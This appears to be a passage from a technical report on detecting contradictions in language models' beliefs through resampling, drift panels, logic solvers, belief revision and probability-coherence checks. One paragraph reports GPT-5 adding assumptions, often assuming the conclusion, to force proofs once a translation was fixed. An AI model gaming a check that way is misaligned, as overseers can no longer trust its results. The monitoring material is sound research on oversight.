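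The grouping probably produced some of this agreement. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead of by entailment, and two summaries that differ in one figure have very similar embeddings. On handwritten cheques, where a single misread digit makes the answer wrong, standard semantic entropy scored exactly 50% on GPT-5.4. A variant that measured how similar the answers were, without grouping them, scored 77%, so the samples evidently differed in ways that the grouping had discarded. A monitor can avoid this by extracting the commitment and comparing the number, date or name directly.

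A model's answers can also differ without being wrong. One question in the study was how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four may have good knowledge of the subject. The checker has to specify the jurisdiction before it can treat different answers as a sign of error.

Sampling answers with more randomness does not reliably help. Pawar and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2. Among questions that require combining several facts, the share whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, and their combined detectors improved. On ambiguous questions, the same detectors did best at 0.5 and fell below chance at 1.2.

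### Re-asking a fixed panel

Resampling can also reveal that a model has changed. The checker stores many answers to each of a fixed set of questions as a baseline, then asks the same questions again every week. It can't rely on the provider's version numbers to detect changes. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, cites earlier research in which ChatGPT's accuracy and style drifted without any change to its version label. The questions should have fixed answers or name a date, as in "Did the billing API use REST on 2 March?", so that changes in the world don't affect the correct answers.

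Suppose the model answered "yes" to this question 45 times out of 50 at baseline and 30 times out of 50 this week. The shares are 0.9 and 0.6, and the pooled share is 75/100 = 0.75. The standard test divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (0.9 − 0.6) / √(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 3.5.

If the model's tendency to answer "yes" had stayed the same, a difference this large in either direction would occur about once in 1,900 comparisons. With one question, that would be strong evidence of a change.

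A fall from 45 to 30 is weaker evidence of change when many questions are tested. Testing 100 questions weekly means 5,200 comparisons a year, which at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 260 false alarms even if the model never changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For one week's 100 questions the threshold becomes 0.05%, so the fall from 45 to 30, with a p-value of about 0.053%, is not quite significant.

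A stricter threshold also misses more real changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore judges a detector by both its false alarms and its misses. With the corrected threshold and 50 samples in each period, the checker would miss a true fall from 90% to 60% about half the time, compared with about 7% of the time with 100 samples in each. It makes sense to collect a large baseline at the start, since every later comparison uses it and the original model may no longer be available.

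A much cheaper method can detect that *something* has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities of possible first tokens of its reply. These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so they compare averages over several requests. They then shuffle the old and new results together many times and count how often a random split differs at least as much as the real one did. This permutation test would also work for panel questions with more than two answers.

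The method could detect a single step of further training on small open models. Chauvin and colleagues then used it to monitor 189 endpoints (addresses where companies serve models) every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes among the 14 endpoints from the provider Fireworks and eleven among the 71 from Chutes. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour.

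A change in the response to "x" doesn't show which of the model's beliefs changed, or whether any did. It would be sensible to run the cheap test continuously and the panel whenever the test raises an alarm. This isn't always possible, because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the necessary probabilities. But running the panel every week is also affordable. At the algebra questions' price per answer, 50 answers to each of 100 questions every week would cost about $100 a year, though questions that call for long reasoning would cost far more.

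### Errors that do not vary

The main weakness of resampling is that it finds no contradiction when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly, drew 15 more samples for each, and separated the errors that appeared in every sample from those that varied. Semantic entropy scored 82% to 92% on the errors that varied, but only 36% to 54% on the stable ones. A score below 50% means that the detector rated the wrong answers as safer than the right ones, which can happen because right answers sometimes vary and these wrong ones did not.

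Among Llama and Qwen models from 2024 with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples. The number of stable errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, possibly because training data repeats the same misconceptions. If newer models follow this pattern, resampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. The low scores on GPT-5.4 are consistent with this pattern, although the grouping problem makes them hard to interpret.

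Stable errors are often specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a stable error. Asking a second model would therefore expose many of these errors, but the second model is an outside source and could be the one that is wrong.

Resampling the checker's own judgement has a similar limit. Zhang and Li's ConsistencyGate controls which facts an agent may save to its memory. It asks a language model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the available context supports a new fact, and saves the fact if the average is at least 0.7. In two of their tests, the gate worked as a contradiction monitor, because the correct facts were already in memory and each new claim either agreed with one of them or changed a detail, such as the country someone had moved from.

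Half of the new claims were false. In the first set of real conversations, the gate saved 29 of 50 true claims and 15 of 50 false ones, cutting the false share of saved claims to 34.1%. In the second set, it saved 38 of 41 true claims and 22 of 41 false ones, cutting the false share to 36.7%. On short synthetic texts, it cut the false share to 1.2% without rejecting any true facts. Zhang and Li regard that result as an upper bound on the gate's performance, because the contexts were unambiguous and the planted errors were easy to spot.

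Extra samples helped little. On the synthetic texts, going from one sample to ten raised the share of saved facts that were true by at most about one percentage point. Averaging reduces random variation in the judge's ratings, but it doesn't correct a misreading that recurs in every sample. The choice of judge mattered more. With Llama 3.3 70B in place of Qwen2.5 32B, the false share on the first set of conversations fell to 19.0%, and the gate saved more of the true facts.

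Resampling can also miss answers that change when the question is reworded. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for forecasts using four paraphrases of each question, and in about 31% of cases two of the forecasts differed by more than 20 percentage points. When they repeated one wording four times, this happened in 6% of cases. Randomness therefore accounted for less than 20% of these large differences, and a checker that only repeated its questions would have missed most of them. In both experiments, each forecast was the median of several runs, which removes some randomness.

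### Asking around an answer

A model that answers a question correctly every time can still change its answer when given misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, accuracy on the same questions fell to 33.8%. In one case, the model had consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after reading that several other agents agreed on Palis.

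Xu and colleagues proposed testing the surrounding facts as well. Their *Neighbor-Consistency Belief* score combines how often the model answers the main question correctly, p*, with how often it answers each of m related questions correctly, p₁ to pₘ:

S = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

If the model always answers the main question correctly and answers two neighbours correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If the model always gets even one neighbour wrong, the score is zero.

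One study used 2,000 facts that don't change over time, each with a main question and about eight related questions, called neighbours. It drew 30 answers to each main question and 10 to each neighbour. Among main questions that four models had answered correctly every time, it compared the 35% with the highest neighbour scores against the 35% with the lowest. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points in the high-scoring group and by 23 to 29 in the low-scoring group. The neighbours therefore provided information that 30 repetitions of the main question did not.

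A monitor can't use this score directly, because calculating it requires the correct answers. If the monitor used the model's most common answers instead, an error the model makes every time would again get a full score. The monitor can still ask about neighbouring facts and check whether the answers are consistent with each other, but this requires explicit rules about how the facts are related.

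Dies and colleagues measure something similar without needing the right answer to each question they test. They define the *graded stability* of a belief as the share of other statements the model doesn't reject under which the belief survives. In symbols,

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x),

where Pr(P | x) is the model's estimated confidence in P given x, and t is the lowest confidence at which the model still counts as believing something. Suppose there are 200 such statements, and confidence in "Oslo is in Norway" stays above t given 176 of them. Its stability is then 0.88. To estimate these probabilities, Dies and colleagues trained a probe on statements with known labels and applied it to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

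To test whether stability predicts behaviour, researchers paired beliefs that a model held with similar confidence but different stability, then challenged each belief three times in conversation. The less stable beliefs changed more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of one to three percentage points per challenge, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which outside users of a closed model don't have.

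As Dies and colleagues point out, a false belief that resists all counterevidence would also score very well on stability. For a monitor, low stability is probably most useful for choosing which beliefs to ask about again first.

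## Checking a growing belief set with a solver

Suppose a model makes three statements about a company's systems over a month:

- Billing stores card numbers.
- Every system that stores card numbers encrypts its database.
- Billing doesn't encrypt its database.

As with the earlier statements about the backup, any two of these can be true together but all three can't, so comparing them in pairs would miss the conflict.

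A *solver* can test the whole set at once. If c stands for "billing stores card numbers" and e for "billing encrypts its database", the statements applied to billing become c, c → e ("if c, then e") and ¬e ("not e"). The solver looks for a way to assign true or false to c and e that makes every statement true. Here c has to be true and e has to be false, which makes c → e false, so the set is unsatisfiable.

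Each added letter doubles the number of possible assignments, from four with two letters to about a quadrillion with fifty. Solvers rarely need to try them all, because setting one letter to true or false has consequences that rule out many assignments. A SAT solver handles statements that are either true or false. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also handles numbers, so it could find the conflict in the earlier example about the backup and the build times. A single call to a solver covers every pair, trio and larger group in the belief set, although the work can grow steeply as the set grows.

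### Deciding which belief to give up

AI researchers wrote programs to keep beliefs consistent long before language models existed. In the 1970s Jon Doyle designed the *truth maintenance system*, which *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes as an independent module that maintained beliefs for a problem-solving program. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) explains that the module records a justification for each belief. Suppose a program infers that billing encrypts its database because billing stores card numbers and every system that stores card numbers encrypts its database. If the program later withdraws the claim that billing stores card numbers, the module can withdraw the conclusion too, without working everything out again. It can also trace a conflict back to the assumptions behind it, so that the program revises one of those assumptions instead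 of its most recent choice.

A monitor can keep the same records for conclusions it derives itself, but usually not for the model's statements, because the model's basis for them is unknown.

Belief revision theory studies how to choose which beliefs to give up. Its standard framework, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists three AGM operations: *expansion* adds a sentence and removes nothing, *contraction* removes a sentence, and *revision* adds a sentence while removing others. AGM's belief sets contain all the logical consequences of their members, so they are infinitely large. A monitor instead stores only the commitments and uses the solver to work out their consequences.

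*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) points out that contraction removes a belief without asserting its negation. A system that repairs a contradiction by withdrawing "billing doesn't encrypt its database" reopens the question of whether it does. If the system instead recorded that billing *does* encrypt its database, it would add a claim that the model never made.

Logic can't settle which of the three statements about billing is wrong. According to *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), the AGM framework requires an order of preference among beliefs but gives little guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts.

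### Weighing beliefs against each other

*BeliefBank* gave each of the model's answers a weight between 0 and 1 based on the model's confidence in it, and gave each rule a penalty for being violated. A solver then looked for the assignment of true and false that minimised the total weight of the answers it overturned and the rules it violated, which is a *weighted MaxSAT* problem.

Suppose the claim about card numbers has a weight of 0.9, the encryption rule 0.8, and the claim that billing doesn't encrypt its database 0.6. The solver has four options:

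| Billing stores card numbers | Billing encrypts its database | What this breaks | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The claim that billing doesn't encrypt | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | The encryption rule | 0.8 |
| No | No | The claim about card numbers | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | Both claims about billing | 1.5 |

The option that gives up the least total weight is to decide that billing encrypts its database after all. This changes if the model's statements also include, with a weight of 0.5, that billing failed an encryption audit, and a rule with a weight of 1 links failing the audit to a lack of encryption. Deciding that billing encrypts its database would then give up a weight of at least 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the best option becomes giving up the encryption rule, which has a weight of 0.8.

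*BeliefBank* tested this on yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. The F1 score, which penalises both accepting false sentences and rejecting true ones, rose from 69.3% to 85.8%. The model accepted about 98% of the true sentences but also many false ones, including that a poodle is a bathroom. The method suited these errors because rules about which categories exclude each other can catch them.

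For example, the model had accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have broken several other rules, so the solver rejected "a pine is a vertebrate". In another case the model had correctly denied that a rat is a cat. But it also believed that rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak rules linked those traits to cats. The combined weight of those rules led the solver to change the answer to "a rat is a cat".

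Letting a monitor make such changes is risky. In the first billing example, the solver would have deleted a warning about unencrypted card numbers, which could be the most important true statement in the log. It would be safer to use the weights to decide which statement a person should check first.

Kassner and colleagues supplied *BeliefBank*'s rules themselves, selecting most from an existing database of common knowledge. A deployed monitor would need rules about far more subjects. The researchers suggest asking the model for these rules, with questions such as whether something can be both an animal and a plant, though they expect this to add noise.

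### Adding one commitment at a time

Salla and colleagues built a system that checks for conflicts after every answer. Each test case starts with a *case file*, a set of facts and rules that the model has to treat as true. If φ(P) is the case file written in logic and ψₜ is the commitment from the model's answer number t, the belief set B grows as follows:

B₀ = φ(P), and Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ ∧ ψₜ,

where ∧ means "and". Suppose the case file contains only the rule that every system storing card numbers encrypts its database. This doesn't settle anything about billing, so a careful model would answer "unknown" to questions about it. Instead, the model labels "billing stores card numbers" as entailed, which adds c. The belief set (c → e) ∧ c is satisfiable. The model then labels "billing encrypts its database" as contradicted, which adds ¬e and makes the set unsatisfiable.

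The system next gets the conflicting subset of commitments, known as an *unsat core*, from the solver. Here the core is c and ¬e. If the solver can't supply a core, the system can find one by deletion. It removes each commitment in turn and tests the rest. If the rest still conflict, the removed commitment wasn't needed for the conflict and stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. This process would remove an unrelated claim about billing's API.

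The system then gives the model the core, and the model proposes a repair. It can change its latest label, weaken the latest commitment or withdraw earlier ones. Among the proposals that restore satisfiability, the system picks the one that withdraws the fewest earlier commitments. It breaks ties first by choosing a proposal that keeps the latest label, and then by choosing the simplest commitment. After two failed attempts, the system records the latest answer as "unknown".

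This procedure favours the model's earlier answers. The belief set was satisfiable before the latest answer, so changing that answer to "unknown" will always restore satisfiability without withdrawing anything earlier. In the example, the procedure would withdraw the claim about encryption, but if the two questions had come in the opposite order, it would have withdrawn the claim about card numbers. Favouring earlier answers is a poor default for a deployed model, because its latest statement may be a correction based on new evidence.

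Once a belief set is unsatisfiable, it stays unsatisfiable as it grows, so a monitor that only reports conflicts would flag every later answer. To avoid this, the monitor can keep the full log but run the solver on a working copy, removing each unsatisfiable core from the copy until the rest is satisfiable.

### How often the answers fit together

Salla and colleagues use four measures for a set of answers:

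- *Set consistency* is the share of case files whose final belief set is satisfiable.
- *Prefix consistency* is the share of steps at which the belief set so far is satisfiable.
- *Contradiction density* is the share of steps at which the set goes from satisfiable to unsatisfiable.
- *Revision cost* is the average number of commitments that would have to change to restore satisfiability.

For example, a model might answer six questions, with the fifth answer causing a conflict that changing one answer would fix. This case scores 0 for set consistency, 4/6 for prefix consistency, 1/6 for contradiction density and 1 for revision cost.

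The benchmark has 390 case files: 120 about relations between things, 100 about times and capacities, 80 about policies, and 90 that deliberately leave out information. The paper also reports 2,450 "query bundles", but these are probably single questions. It describes five to eight questions per case file, and 2,450 bundles across 390 files is about 6.3 per file.

The table shows set consistency and accuracy for the five models that Salla and colleagues tested most thoroughly. "Direct" means the model answered each question separately without writing out its reasoning.

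| Model | Set consistency, direct | With checking | With checking and repair | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, checking and repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

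The first column of figures is the most useful for a monitor. These older models contradicted themselves or the case file in 44% to 54% of cases, even with only about six questions per case, so a checker would have had many contradictions to find.

Checking alone, which changes a conflicting answer to "unknown", raised set consistency by 0.31 to 0.34. Repair added another 0.06 to 0.08. Much of this gain follows from the design, since removing every conflicting commitment should leave a satisfiable set however bad the remaining answers are. Why checking alone didn't reach 1.00 is less clear. Salla and colleagues mention failed extractions, solver timeouts and cases with too many conflicts to repair, but they don't say how much each contributed.

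They report that the share of "unknown" answers changed by less than one percentage point, and conclude that the gains didn't come from abstaining more. This figure is puzzling too, because if checking makes another 30% of case files satisfiable, and each of those needs at least one of its roughly six answers changed to "unknown", the share should rise by about five points.

Accuracy is more informative, because the system doesn't directly optimise it. Accuracy was four or five points higher with checking and repair than with direct answers, but only one point higher than when the model wrote out its reasoning first. A majority vote over 20 samples was the most accurate method, beating repair by one point on every model. But it left 37% to 47% of the belief sets unsatisfiable, because it votes on each question separately.

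Checking took 26% to 33% more time than answering directly, and checking with repair took 44% to 58% more, while the 20-sample vote took more than two and a half times as long. Showing the model the unsat core raised average set consistency to 0.91, compared with 0.88 when the system only asked the model to try again.

### Translating real statements into logic

Checking is easier on the benchmark than it would be in deployment. The model answers with one of three labels, all the questions share one set of premises, and the logic is simple enough for a solver to decide. Even so, Salla and colleagues' system extracted the right commitment in only 91% to 95% of human-checked cases, depending on the domain. At 93% accuracy, a belief set of 1,000 commitments would contain about 70 wrong ones. In all the extraction failures they examined, the system fell back to "unknown", but a mistranslation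 that is still valid logic may not cause an error.

Ordinary statements also leave out the assumptions that connect them. Almeida and Casals call these statements inconsistent: John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, the two are compatriots, and Massaguassú is in Brazil and isn't a country. A solver given only these statements would find them satisfiable, because none rules out compatriots being born in different countries. To find the conflict, it would also need the rule that people are citizens of the country where they were born. That rule is often true but has many exceptions, and a solver that treated it as strict would report false contradictions about people whose parents had emigrated.

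Many statements in a work log are like this. "Backups finish by midnight" usually means that they normally do, and one late backup doesn't make it false. Logicians have developed systems for reasoning with exceptions, such as default logic, but the solvers in these studies use classical logic, where a single exception refutes a general rule. Weighted rules help somewhat, but they risk more errors like classifying a rat as a cat.

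Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, measured how much judgments of entailment and contradiction depend on unstated assumptions. They took clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a claim that the clause might support or contradict. When they relabelled 400 of these pairs by strict logic, 89 changed from "entailed" or "contradicted" to "neutral", and only 18 changed in the other direction. One agreement covered all information disclosed, in any form. By their strict standard, this didn't entail that spoken information could be confidential, because that requires assuming that speech is a form of disclosure. Their annotators agreed on 81% of labels, so even trained people often disagree about what a sentence strictly implies.

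They then had five models translate the clauses and claims into logic and passed the results to Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Accuracy ranged from 42.1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%. Some translations contained invented assumptions, such as obligations that outlast the agreement. Llama also failed to produce usable code in 28.7% of cases, even after three attempts to fix it. Depending on the model, this method reported a false contradiction in 0.5% to 4.7% of cases and missed a real one in 2.0% to 7.7%.

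Wang and colleagues also asked the five models to do the formal reasoning themselves, without the solver. Every model sometimes presented a conclusion as the result of formal reasoning when the real solver returned "neutral" for the same formulas. This happened in 15.3% of cases for the best model and 52.5% for the worst. A monitor should therefore run the real solver and log its output.

A solver can also miss a contradiction when two statements are translated correctly but in unrelated terms. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives several ways to translate "Every student passed some exam". One treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, and another uses a single property, "passed some exam". Both capture the sentence, but the solver treats them as unrelated. Similarly, a checker might translate one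 statement as "billing encrypts its database" and another as "billing stores its data as plain text", and the solver would find no contradiction. The checker needs a shared vocabulary and background rules that link its terms.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) built such vocabularies for 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. To test a translation, they had a model turn a rule into logic, turn the result back into English, and translate that into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, 45% to 67% of rules passed at first. After a model diagnosed which step went wrong and redid it, 79% to 95% passed.

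The low initial figures overstate the errors in the first translation, because either of the later steps may have caused a failure. One of the researchers compared 25 of the formulas with the original rules, without knowing which had passed. Of these, 21 captured the rule fully, and the other four had one detail wrong. Eight of the 11 that had failed the test were fully correct. The test can also pass a bad translation. If the first step drops a condition, the English version won't contain it, so the second formula will omit it too.

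Some of the recurring errors would be especially harmful in a monitor. When a rule suspended a duty in certain circumstances, the English version sometimes restated the exception as a requirement, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning. An error like that could make two compatible statements look contradictory. Other translations confused "and" with "or", or omitted a condition on which a numerical limit depended. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) adds that some sentences are too ambiguous to have a single correct translation.

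In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models distort a translation to get a desired result. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 logic problems to translate and solve in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When asked to prove a specified answer, the models usually reported failure rather than forcing a proof. But when the researchers finalized the translation before asking for a proof, GPT-5 added assumptions in 107 of 909 runs, and more than half of these assumed the conclusion. A checker can prevent this by blocking edits to the formulas once the translation is finished. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to catch because they were in the translation. It once translated a design "by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the model judging the translations missed the mistake.

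A set may therefore be unsatisfiable because of a translation error rather than a contradiction in the monitored model's beliefs. *VERUS-LM* (2025), a system that combines a language model with a solver, treats unsatisfiability as a sign of such an error. If the translated description of a problem is unsatisfiable, the system shows the language model the conflicting parts and asks it to redo the translation. This makes sense when the original text is probably consistent, but a monitor can't assume consistency because it is looking for inconsistent texts.

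False alarms could easily outnumber real contradictions. Suppose a checker examines 1,000 groups of related statements. Ten groups contain a real contradiction, and translation errors create a false one in 2% of the rest. Even if the checker finds all ten real contradictions, it will also report about 20 false ones, so about two-thirds of its reports will be wrong.

The unsat core makes each report easier to check. A round-trip test on every statement in the log would take several model calls per statement, but the checker needs to test only the statements in the core, and there may be only three. The checker can list any background rules the conflict depends on, so that a person can decide whether they hold. It can also show a second model the original sentences, with their dates and context, and ask whether they could all be true.

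## Checking probabilities against one another

A solver needs statements that are either true or false, but many of a model's beliefs come in degrees. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the billing system's move to a new database will finish by Thursday and a 55% chance that it will finish by Friday. Rounded to true or false, both statements become "true", and a solver finds no conflict. But the probabilities can't both be right, because a move that finishes by Thursday has also finished by Friday. Rounding can also exaggerate a conflict. A model that gives 51% to finishing by Friday and 51% to not finishing by Friday would seem, after rounding, to accept both a statement and its negation, although its probabilities add up to only two points more than 100%. A test for probabilities therefore has to measure how large the inconsistency is.

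### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the move will finish by Friday and a 60% chance that it won't. If these are its real probabilities, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the move finishes by Friday, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bettor sells it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one pays out, so the model gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whatever happens. If it had given 40% to each, the bettor would have bought both tickets from it for 80 cents and collected $1.

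A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that is certain to win. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, build on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that, for any finite set of events, a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent. A search for Dutch books is therefore sound and complete for the questions it covers, as long as the checker has the logical relations among those questions right.

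Language models rarely bet, and when researchers asked them to, many bet against their own forecasts. The argument against incoherent forecasts doesn't depend on betting, though, because such forecasts are also less accurate than they need to be. If inaccuracy is the sum of squared errors, a model that gives a 60% chance that the move finishes by Friday and a 60% chance that it doesn't scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whatever happens. Forecasts of 50% and 50% would be more accurate, scoring 0.50 either way.

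Full coherence is hard to achieve because a forecaster must recognise every logical relation among its questions. The theory of logical induction relaxes this requirement for reasoners with limited computing time. The checks below use relations simple enough that a capable model should recognise them.

### The main checks

Paleka and colleagues use ten checks, and the table lists the six main ones. F(P) is the probability the model assigns to P. In the examples, P is "the move finishes by Friday" and Q is "the supplier delivers on time", except where the table gives another relation.

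| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 60% and 60% |
| Paraphrase, where P and Q mean the same | F(P) = F(Q) | 60% and 45% |
| Consequence, where P implies Q | F(P) ≤ F(Q) | 90% by Thursday, 55% by Friday |
| Conjunction | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | P 80%, Q 70%, both 40% |
| Conditional probability | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | P 50%, Q given P 80%, both 30% |
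| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | Q 50%, P given Q 80%, P given not Q 20%, P 70% |

The probability of a conjunction has a lower limit as well as an upper one, and the lower limit is easier to miss. If P has an 80% chance of being true and Q has a 70% chance, then P has a 20% chance of being false and Q has a 30% chance. Even if they are never false together, the chance that at least one is false is only 50%. The chance that both are true must therefore be at least 50%, so an answer of 40% is too low.

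Under the expected-evidence rule, a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts the model would make after learning whether Q is true, weighted by how likely each case is. In the example, on-time delivery would raise the forecast to 80% and late delivery would lower it to 20%. The two cases are equally likely, so the forecast today should be 50%. If it is 70% instead, then by the model's own probabilities it should fall by an average of 20 percentage points once the model learns whether the delivery was on time.

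These rules apply only if the model has the same information when it answers each question, so a monitor should ask all the questions in a group at about the same time.

### Measuring the violation as a guaranteed profit

If prices were fixed, a bettor with a Dutch book could repeat the same bets and win an unlimited amount from even a small incoherence. To get a useful measure, Paleka and colleagues imagine a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. Moving the price of a statement from p₀ to p earns log p − log p₀ if the statement is true and log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it is false. The *arbitrage metric* V is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that V is also the largest improvement in score that someone could guarantee by correcting the forecasts.

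For negation, write a for F(P) and b for F(not P). The bettor moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they add up to one. The total profit is

2 log p − log(a(1 − b)) if P is true, and
2 log(1 − p) − log((1 − a)b) if P is false.

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal. Solving for p at that point gives

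V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Take a model that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. Then √(0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.447 and √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.548, which add up to about 0.995. The natural logarithm of 0.995 is about −0.005, so V ≈ 0.01. The bettor's new prices are about 0.45 and 0.55, and these would have scored better than the model's own forecasts whatever happened. (Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster, ArbitrageForecaster, that replaces its answers with corrected ones like these.)

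They use a threshold of 0.01, so a pair of 50% and 60% narrowly fails. Small errors count for very little, since 50% and 51% score about 0.0001. The earlier bet's 60% and 60% score about 0.04, so doubling the excess from 10 to 20 percentage points roughly quadruples V.

The metric is also stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation are 0.1 away from summing to 1, as are forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, but their V is about 0.057, more than five times as high. This makes sense for many uses. If the event were a successful backup, the difference between an 11% and a 1% chance of failure would matter a great deal.

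Because V is always a profit, the checker can add up scores from different checks. Fluri and colleagues had used a separate measure for each check, which made scores hard to compare across checks.

### Allowing for noise

The second measure of Paleka and colleagues, the *frequentist metric*, asks whether random error could account for a violation. Imagine a forecaster with a perfect simulator of the world, who runs it 400 times for each question and reports how often the event occurs. Its forecasts would still vary by chance. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. For negation, the metric divides the gap by a measure of the expected variation:

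v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when the model is certain. Paleka and colleagues report a violation if v is above 0.129. A forecaster with 400 simulations would exceed that value in about one of every 100 pairs. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 scores about 0.143 and fails, while 0.5 and 0.59 scores 0.128 and passes, so the cutoff is in nearly the same place under both metrics.

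The test needs some tolerance because a model's answers vary from run to run. The figure of 400 simulations only sets how strict the test is, and is not an estimate of that variation for a particular model. It is better for a monitor to measure the variation directly by repeating some questions, as two of the recent studies below do. The monitor should also average the signed errors over many questions, because a small bias may be real even if it stays within the threshold every time.

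### Generating and checking the questions

Paleka and colleagues' automated pipeline began with 242 quality-checked questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and questions a model had written from news articles. Another 1,000 synthetic questions were about events up to 2028.

GPT-4o then wrote the related questions. A negation needs one base question, but a conjunction needs two, and random pairs tend to produce odd questions, such as one about SpaceX's value given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. The pipeline therefore had a model rate 2,000 possible combinations by how relevant their questions were to each other, and kept the best 200 for each check.

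Next, the pipeline used another model call to reject groups whose questions didn't have the intended relation, for example because the detailed criteria for "not P" weren't the exact opposite of those for P. It then asked the tested model each question separately and scored the answers with both metrics.

The verification step matters because a mistake in a question looks like a mistake in a forecast. One of the paper's examples asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its detailed criteria count any landing up to 31 December 2030. If a related question used only one of those deadlines, a model could answer both questions correctly and still appear to contradict itself.

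### Early results

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues judged GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to be "very inconsistent" forecasters. For instance, the models sometimes predicted a worse sporting record for a later year than for an earlier one.

A year later, Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the strongest reasoning models. The table shows how often its answers scored at least 0.01 on the arbitrage metric.

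| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% |
| Conditional probability | 41% | 66% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% |

The negation check would have sent more than half of o1-mini's questions to a monitor's reviewers. The lower failure rates for consequence and conjunction don't show that o1-mini handled those relations better, because both rules allow a range of answers, whereas the other four require an exact match. Two random probabilities would satisfy the consequence rule half the time, but would almost never add up to one, as the negation rule requires. The more consistent forecasters in the study tended to be more accurate, though the strength of this link varied widely from check to check.

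### A model that returns only probabilities

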